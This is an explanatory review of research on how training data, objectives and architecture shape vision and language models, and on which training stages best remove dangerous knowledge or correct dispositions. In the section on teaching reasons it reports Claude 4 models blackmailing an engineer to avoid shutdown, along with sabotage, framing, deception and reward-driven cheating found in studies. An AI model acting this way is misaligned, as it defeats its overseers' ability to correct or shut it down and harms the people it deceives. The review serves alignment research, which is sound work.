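Large comparisons of trained models disagree about which factor matters most because they measure different outcomes and because the models they compare differ more in some respects than in others. The largest comparisons use vision models, because hundreds are available to download and developers have trained them with a wider range of objectives than they have used for language models.

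### Three large comparisons

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 models by how well they predict brain activity. In the usual test, researchers show the same images to a model and to people, then fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to the brain's responses. The team compared models that differed in only one respect. Convolutional networks did about as well as transformers, and models trained on images alone did about as well as models trained to match images with text. The choice of training images made the largest and most consistent difference.

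Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 models and concluded that the objective matters most. They measured whether the similarities between models stay in the same order when the images change. Suppose three pairs of models have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 on photographs of flowers, and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 on medical scans. Every pair is less similar on the scans, but the correlation between the two lists is 1, so the similarities are perfectly consistent. Across 23 image datasets, the average correlation was 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest between models trained on labels and models trained on captions.

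*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 models and found no single factor that explains which features recur across them. The team broke each model's representation of 22,248 photographs into 50 dimensions, some of which correspond to recognizable groups such as animals or food. A dimension's universality score measures how closely other models reproduce it, and a model's score is the average over its dimensions. The team then compared groups of models in which one factor varied and the others stayed roughly the same.

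| What varied | What stayed the same | Models | Share of variance (ω²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Training on ImageNet labels | 64 | 7%, not significant |
| Task | Architecture and images | 23 | 60%, significant |
| Objective: images alone, captions, or both | Type of architecture and images | 9 | 38%, not significant |

In two other comparisons, neither a larger version of ImageNet nor the type of self-supervised objective had a significant effect.

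### Omega squared

The percentages in the table are values of *omega squared* (ω²), the share of variance explained by a factor, corrected for chance. Suppose two models trained on data A flatter users 1% and 3% of the time, and two trained on data B do so 5% and 7% of the time. The overall mean is 4%, and the squared deviations from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If we replace each rate with its group's average, 2% or 6%, the squared deviations add up to 16. The uncorrected share, *eta squared*, is therefore 16/20, or 80%.

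This is too high, because the group averages would differ a little by chance even if the data had no effect. The variation within the groups is the remaining 4. Dividing it by 2 (four models minus two groups) gives 2 as an estimate of the chance variance. Omega squared subtracts this estimate from the top of the fraction, once for every group after the first, and adds it once to the bottom:

ω² = (16 − 2)/(20 + 2) = 64%.

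The correction matters most for small sets of models. Even if three groups don't really differ, eta squared averages 25% with nine models and 3% with 64. For the nine models in the table, eta squared is 56% when calculated from the test statistics that Mahner and colleagues published, and the correction lowers it to 38%. That is still a large share, and with so few models, the nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the objective doesn't matter.

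The 60% for task and the 7% for architecture are shares of the variance in two different populations, so they don't show that the task matters nine times as much as the architecture. The 23 networks in the task comparison all had low universality, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, while the median for all 162 models was 0.22. Their tasks also ranged widely, from removing noise to recognizing objects. The 95% confidence interval for architecture extends up to 29%, so a moderate effect is possible.

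### The outcome can decide the winner

Models with very different representations can predict brain activity equally well. Suppose a brain area responds equally to an object's size and its color. One model represents size strongly and color weakly, and another does the reverse. The fitted weights can amplify whichever feature is weak, so both models predict the brain area perfectly, even though a direct comparison would find them very different. Conwell and colleagues warn that the standard methods may be too flexible, because models with clearly different representations often scored about the same. Direct comparisons can also mislead. *Representation Biases* points out that networks represent some features, such as simple ones, more strongly than others, so a feature's strength is not always a good guide to its importance.

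Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, suggest a way to reconcile the first two studies. They examined sets of networks that differed only in random seed, only in architecture or only in task. In each set, most dimensions were specific to one network, but a few appeared in all the networks, and these few were the most similar to human brain activity. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly changed its measured similarity to the brain. Architecture and objective could therefore change much of what a network represents without changing that similarity. The measure that Ciernik and colleagues used also reflects the other dimensions, where the objective may matter more.

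The factor that matters most can change with the test, even when the models stay the same. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) tested one collection of vision models in three ways. They fitted a formula that predicted each model's score from its dataset size, training method, architecture and number of weights. Then they shuffled one factor at a time among the models and measured how much worse the predictions became. For judging how different two quadrilaterals look, shuffling dataset size lowered the fit (R²) by 0.84, and shuffling the training method lowered it by 0.05. Dataset size also mattered most for predicting how hard people find it to pick out a shape they have just seen. But for matching photographs to simple geometric drawings, the training method mattered most. Shuffling it lowered the fit by 0.78,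 compared with 0.14 for dataset size.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured sycophancy at 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. But dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every post-trained one. A researcher who measured only one of these behaviors would attribute sycophancy to pretraining or post-training, depending on which one they chose.

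### Narrow ranges and overlapping factors

A factor that hardly varies can't account for much variance, and the vision studies varied their training images by very different amounts. Pajot and colleagues note that image content has had an effect mainly among fairly small datasets, and most strongly in models trained on a very restricted domain, such as faces alone. For example, *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* reports that networks with the same architecture predicted brain responses better after training on varied objects or scenes than after training only on faces.

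Ciernik and colleagues left such specialized models out of their main comparison. In a separate test, they took four convolutional architectures and compared versions trained on ImageNet with versions trained only on scenes. The training images mattered in this test, with more consistent similarities among the networks trained on scenes. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because switching from varied images to a narrow domain can have a large effect even if switching between large, varied collections has a small one.

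The objective and the data also tend to change together, because newer methods usually come with bigger datasets. In the main comparison by Ciernik and colleagues, only models trained on captions had used the largest datasets, and none of those models had used ImageNet. Self-supervised models gave the most consistent similarities in that comparison, and did so again in a check on six models that combined two architectures with three objectives. This makes architecture an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the data, because the six models had still trained on different images.

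When factors overlap, analyzing them one at a time can count the same variance twice. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) analyzed factors this way for language models adapted to Bashkir, a Turkic language. The fine-tuning method accounted for 73% of the variance in the models' error in predicting text, the base model for 54% and the seed for 13%, which adds up to 140%. For a measure of whether the models wrote in the right language, the base model accounted for more of the variance (81%) than the method did (27%).

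### Texture and shape

Researchers have more than once revised their explanation of why vision models rely more on texture than on shape. Experiments by Robert Geirhos and colleagues in 2018, and later by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, suggested that the bias comes from the training images and how developers crop and distort them. Before that, the architecture had seemed a likely cause because a convolutional layer combines only neighboring parts of an image. Gentler cropping alone didn't remove the bias, but when Hermann's team combined it with color distortion, noise and blur, the networks classified images by shape more often than by texture.

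Vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image in a single layer, again raised the possibility that architecture matters. Some studies cited by Pajot and colleagues found that transformers rely more on shape than convolutional networks do. But transformers are newer and have often trained on more data, and another study found that they had no consistent advantage in matching human judgments when the dataset and objective were the same. In Pajot and colleagues' own tests with geometric shapes, transformers had a modest advantage over convolutional networks in general, but no significant advantage over ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. The comparison with ConvNeXt included fewer models, so it could have missed a small difference.

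The best-supported influences on texture preference are therefore the training images and how developers process them. Hermann's team also found small effects of architecture and objective.

### Factorial experiments on language models

A *factorial experiment* avoids overlapping factors by training models with planned combinations of choices. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a small transformer with about 51 million weights, using the same corpus throughout. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways. Sengupta trained the 16 versions with an odd number of changes, each with two seeds, for 32 runs in total. Each change is present in half of the runs, so every run helps measure the effect of every change.

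| Change | Average change in loss |
|---|---|
| Many small "expert" subnetworks, with a few active for each token | −0.098 |
| Muon as the optimizer | −0.051 |
| Recurrent layers in place of six of the eight attention layers | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization | −0.019 |
| A gate on the output of attention | +0.002 |

The experts also tripled the total number of weights, which may explain part of their benefit. When Sengupta added only the gate to the original model, the loss fell by 0.019, as much as the average gain from extra normalization. Averaged over the 16 combinations, however, the gate had no benefit. An ordinary ablation and a factorial experiment can give different results for the same change because the ablation measures its effect in one model, while the factorial experiment averages its effect over many combinations of the other changes.

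Most of the gains roughly added up, but some overlapped. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 in models without the recurrent layers and by 0.038 in models with them. Sengupta ran only half the combinations, so an interaction among the other three changes could also have produced this difference. The experiment used one corpus and measured only loss, so it didn't test the effects of data or measure dispositions.

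Other experiments measure dispositions but vary less of the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight harmful behaviors. On its scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. The average increase ranged from 0.001 for one Qwen model to 0.565 for a Mistral model. The models' ranking depended on the behavior. Deception rose by 0.59 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.45 in Llama 3.3 70B, but dangerous content rose by 0.08 in Gemma and 0.28 in Llama.

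These differences can't be attributed to architecture or pretraining data, because the eight models differ in both. The fine-tuning wasn't fully comparable either. The Qwen model that barely changed has standard attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and LoRA didn't adjust the mechanism that replaces attention in the other 48. The team suggests this may explain the tiny effect. Each combination was run with only one seed, so some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

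*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* more cleanly separates the effects of the training text and the "teacher" model when a misaligned teacher passes its misalignment to a student. With the teacher fixed, changing the text changed how much misalignment the student picked up, but the teacher determined which topics and tasks the misalignment affected most. Which factor mattered more therefore depends on whether we measure the amount of misalignment or its pattern across topics and tasks.

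The effects of different factors can also multiply. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* paired eight checkpoints as teachers with the same eight as students and measured how much of a preference for elephants passed from teacher to student. In one typical grid of teacher-student pairs, multiplying a number for the teacher by a number for the student predicted 89% of the variance in pairs left out of the fit, while adding the two numbers predicted 54%. Multiplying did well in three of the four grids. When effects multiply, a stronger teacher makes a large difference to a receptive student and almost none to an unreceptive one, so the size of the teacher's effect depends on the student.

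### A fair comparison for flattery

To test fairly what makes language models flatter, refuse or deceive, researchers could choose two versions each of the corpus, objective, architecture, optimizer and post-training recipe, and train 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each, as Sengupta did. The versions should be realistic alternatives, such as two broad web corpora, since an extreme choice could make any factor look dominant.

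The factorial design also estimates each factor's effect more precisely from the same number of runs. Suppose flattery rates vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 32 runs, each effect is estimated by comparing 16 models with the other 16, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points. Changing one factor at a time from a single baseline would split the same runs among six versions, about five runs each. The standard error would be about 2.5 points, and the experiment could not detect interactions between factors.

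Allen-Zhu adds several controls from research on architectures. All models should see the same data in the same order where possible, with matched resources. Researchers should also tune the learning rate for every design, not only the new one. Allen-Zhu tests models before post-training, so that differences in later data or objectives can't be mistaken for effects of architecture. To study dispositions, researchers would need to test the models again after post-training, because some habits, such as giving in when a user objects, mostly don't appear until then.

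Two seeds may not be enough to compare models reliably. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that the same early training on artificial languages made some runs learn more efficiently and others less, even with identical setups. Researchers also need to vary the pretraining seed separately from the post-training seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier work had never compared refusal across pretraining runs with the same data recipe.

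None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. Sengupta could do 32 runs because the models were tiny and trained on only 300 million tokens, which is probably too little to produce an assistant whose flattery is worth measuring. Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-weight models, which were large enough to show differences in alignment but took so much compute that the team could train each version only once.

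## Where in training should alignment interventions be made?

The best stage for an intervention depends on whether the developer wants to remove knowledge or change a disposition. Filtering pretraining text is the best-tested way to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. Fine-tuning on responses that explain why an action is right has produced some of the largest improvements in dispositions for the least data. Training on documents about a model's intended values can also help, but a few conflicting examples can override them.

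The best training stage for correcting a behavior isn't always the one that caused it. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples may remove a behavior learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining text, and it takes far less computing time than a new pretraining run. But a change late in training may only suppress the behavior, and further training could bring it back.

### Filtering out knowledge

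O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering training data could keep models from learning biology relevant to weapons. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version ran a small classifier on the flagged midtraining documents and discarded only those classified as dangerous. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

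The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about this biology when they had to judge each answer separately, and filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities. The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant text to try to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defenses. One of those defenses, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

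A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defenses work well together. However, no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the answer.

Filtering out whole documents also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering. Both methods worked better on larger models.

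The effect can be much smaller in practice. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from an Anthropic model's pretraining data. This cut the model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third.

Filtering seems less suited to changing dispositions than to removing precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers after safety training. They suggest this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can be toxic or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. This conjecture fits the finding that filters failed to remove most of Olmo 3's assistant habits. Tice and colleagues found that once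 they had added documents about well-behaved AI, filtering out documents that portrayed AI negatively helped very little.

Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, and those models learned this better than the unfiltered one did. This is evidence against the worry that a model needs to know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

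Filtering requires a developer to find nearly all the dangerous text, and it removes the knowledge for every user, including trusted researchers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) instead reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. Text labeled dangerous changes only the reserved weights, which are switched off when the network processes text labeled safe. Text with no clear label can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

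This method tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize in biology, an unlabeled biology document mostly changes those weights. With filtering, the model keeps what it learns from any biology document the filter misses.

The team tested the method by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed general training by 6%. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after RMU, a standard unlearning method. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, so the removal was about as durable as filtering. For the same loss of biology, the model kept more of its other knowledge than models trained on filtered data did.

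In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Switching modules on and off in a model with 800 million weights gave about the same results as training five separate models on differently filtered data. The method also worked in similar tests on virology, using models with up to 5 billion weights. When half the data had no labels, deleting a module removed more knowledge than filtering did.

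Anthropic, which collaborated on this work, hasn't used the method in its Claude models. The tests measured how well the models predict text, not what they can do for a user. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

Developers have to plan for this before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of an already pretrained model. Deleting those parts still left 30 to 37 points of accuracy on a test of hazardous biology, which a separate cleanup step had to remove. A habit such as flattery would be harder to confine with any of these methods because developers would struggle to label the many kinds of text that can teach it.

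### Documents about the model's values

Between pretraining and fine-tuning, a developer can train a model on synthetic documents that describe the rules and motives it should have. Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) called this *model spec midtraining* and found that it affects how a model generalizes from later fine-tuning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) then tested how robust the effect is.

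In one experiment, models had to assign crews to trading runs in a fictional world. Some models trained on documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing out work fairly, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit favored the same crew. The largest model had about 110 billion weights and trained on 190 million tokens of documents. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

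The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where the motives conflicted and the response went against the documents. The charter version now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

The 8,028 ambiguous examples did not favor either motive, so the other 164 could determine which one the model learned. In the same way, one extra data point at *x* = 3 would have determined *c* in the earlier two-weight learner.

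Baines and colleagues couldn't detect this reversal in ordinary chat, where the charter version discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often with and without the conflicting examples.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. The gain shrank when the team removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents.

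The documents' effect also depended on the type of post-training. In a different model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most conditions had only one run, and assigning fictional crews is much simpler than the situations that alignment training has to cover.

### Teaching the reasons

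Anthropic's work on blackmail is the most detailed public account of a developer diagnosing and reducing a harmful disposition. In a fictional test scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes: safety training accidentally encouraged the behavior, other training generalized badly, or safety training had a gap and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

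Researchers concluded that the misbehavior came largely from a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had been ordinary chat, while the test had the model act as an agent with tools. Claude also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if the safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. Training with reinforcement learning reduced the misbehavior even in the baseline model, so reinforcement learning is a less likely cause.

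The team then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets. The table shows how often each resulting model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
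| More refusals of this kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data are the most impressive because the user faces the dilemma in them, rather than the AI. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated test of alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

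The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. To produce responses that discussed ethics, the team added instructions about honesty, transparency and deference to human decisions, which could have improved the responses in other ways. For the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, which describes the values Anthropic intends Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

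In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that stage used tasks designed to make the model harmless, so the result doesn't show that the benefit would last if training rewarded bad behavior. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

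A low score on these tests also doesn't mean a model is safe as an agent. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports four new kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Filtering fine-tuning data has had a smaller effect. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), language models predicted what a model would learn from a dataset, and a filter used the predictions to remove examples. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1, fine-tuning raised the misalignment score by 0.09 with this filter, 0.12 with a simpler classifier and 0.13 with no filter.

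### Steering during fine-tuning

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can change a trait as well as help trace it to training data. In *preventative steering*, a developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

A small example shows how adding flattery during training can prevent a model from learning it. Suppose a model's level of flattery is a single weight, *w*, which starts at 1, and a level of 3 fits the fine-tuning data best. Ordinary training raises *w* to 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the total is already 3 and *w* stays at 1. If the developer adds 4, training lowers *w* to −1, so the finished model flatters less than it did at the start.

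Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found a similar reversal in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Training on "evil" responses pushed the activations toward the trait without steering, but away from it with steering. This reversal only partly explained the protection from steering, because some protection remained when the team removed the part of the training signal that pushed activations toward or away from the trait.

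Fine-tuning on the evil data gave the model an evil score of 91.9 out of 100. Steering lowered this to 37.5 and inoculation prompting to 31.5. The same data also taught a harmless habit, writing in capital letters, and at these settings both methods roughly halved how well the model learned it. Stronger settings nearly eliminated the evil behavior but also blocked the harmless habit. When the model was already evil before training with either method began, steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with training without either method, while inoculation prompting lowered it by less than 1 point.

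Steering a model during training can do less damage than steering it afterwards. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught a model 1,000 new facts, which also made it more likely to invent things. Both kinds of steering could bring this tendency back down to its original level. However, the model answered 79% of questions about the new facts correctly when steered during training, compared with only 37% when steered afterwards.

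The side effects can be hard to predict. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used the method while fine-tuning three models on flattering responses. General knowledge scores hardly changed, but flattery scores were still 28% to 76% at the strongest setting. In a Llama model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test, while compliance with unsafe requests fell slightly on another. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

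### What should developers fix first?

The case for changing pretraining data is strong for dangerous knowledge but mixed for dispositions. Documents about well-behaved AI had a large and lasting effect on two-option questions, but no significant effect on agent tasks in OpenAI's tests. Baines and colleagues' results also suggest that later training can easily override such documents. Adding more documents earlier might work better, but good pretraining data can't make up for post-training that teaches the opposite.

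Others would start with the reward and how the instructions frame it. If the reward favors cheating, training will keep teaching the model to cheat, whatever documents it has been trained on. Inoculation prompting can limit the wider harm, but it may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* reports that using one inoculation instruction during fine-tuning stopped models from identifying as Hitler in ordinary tests, but they still did so 90% of the time when the instruction was put back in the prompt. A better reward avoids this risk but isn't always enough. Claude's blackmail, for example, seems to have come from a lack of relevant safety training, not from a reward for blackmail.

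A third view is that researchers should study inductive bias first, because the same data can produce different motives. The shipping experiment is good evidence that it can, since two models trained on the same 8,192 examples ended up with opposite priorities, but the cause was the documents they had been trained on earlier, not their architecture or optimizer. A developer who can write a few hundred examples in which the motives conflict may not need a theory of inductive bias. The theory matters more when nobody can foresee the relevant situations or check which answers are right, as may happen with models more capable than their developers.

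A sensible order would be to first correct any reward that favors the unwanted behavior, then add examples that distinguish the intended motive from likely alternatives. Research on inductive bias is most useful for cases that such examples can't cover.

### Diagnosing excessive validation of feelings

Suppose a model tells users that their feelings are valid when they only want help with a spreadsheet. Kutasov and colleagues describe a routine for such problems: form a hypothesis about the cause, test it with ablations, and check possible fixes on situations unlike the training data. The developer could write 1,000 practical questions that don't call for sympathy and measure how often the model offers it. Separate questions from people in distress would show whether a fix also removes sympathy where it is welcome.

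The table shows invented results that resemble what Rosser and Lee found for this behavior in Olmo 3. The "suspected tenth" is the 10% of fine-tuning examples that an attribution method ranks highest.

| Model | Unneeded validation |
|---|---|
| Midtrained checkpoint | 3% |
| Fine-tuned on coding problems only | 8% |
| Fine-tuned on all the data | 34% |
| All the data except the suspected tenth | 31% |
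| All the data except a random tenth | 33% |
| Coding problems plus the suspected tenth | 27% |
| All the data, with the suspected tenth rewritten | 11% |
| All the data, with a random tenth rewritten | 30% |

The developer should test the midtrained checkpoint, which predates fine-tuning. It rarely validates feelings, which suggests that fine-tuning is the source. For a fair comparison, the test should use the same chat format and begin the checkpoint's response with a typical assistant opening. If the checkpoint had already validated feelings about 30% of the time, the next step would have been to test still earlier checkpoints. In that case, corrective fine-tuning might still have been the cheapest remedy, but deleting fine-tuning examples probably wouldn't have helped. A trait direction in the checkpoint's activations, like those that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found, wouldn't be enough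 to show that it habitually validates feelings.

Training on an unrelated slice of the data, such as coding problems, produces little of the behavior here, so the behavior probably comes from the conversational data. If coding problems alone had raised the rate to 30%, almost any assistant data would probably bring it out. In that case, the developer should try to change the assistant's general character, using documents about its values, responses that explain when sympathy helps, or preventative steering.

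Removing the tenth of the data suspected of teaching the habit hardly lowers its rate, but adding that tenth to the coding problems raises the rate from 8% to 27%. The suspected examples can therefore teach the habit, but so can others in the dataset. This favors rewriting the responses in the suspected tenth over deleting them, and rewriting them does lower the rate to 11%. Rewriting a random tenth has much less effect, so the choice of examples matters. If removal had worked, deleting the examples would have been simpler. If neither removing nor adding them had made a difference, the attribution method would probably have picked the wrong examples.

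Developers can repeat training with different seeds to measure how much a behavior varies by chance. Suppose identical training runs differ with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A comparison between two single runs then has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so a 2-point difference between removing suspected examples and removing random ones could easily be due to chance. With eight runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 2 points. If the rate of the behavior ranged from 5% to 60% between seeds, the data would leave it largely undetermined. The developer should then add examples of practical questions with direct answers, because keeping the run with the lowest rate would fix only that model, and the next one trained the same way could show the behavior again.

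**Varying the objective.** The developer next preference-tunes the model trained on the rewritten examples, using two different objectives on the same pairs. If unneeded validation returns under both, the preferred responses probably contain too much of it, and the developer should balance the pairs. If it returns under only one, changing that objective or its settings may be enough. For reinforcement learning, the developer can start two runs from the same weights and lower the reward for unneeded validation in one. If the habit returns only with the original reward, that reward needs fixing, because it would otherwise undo the work on the fine-tuning data.
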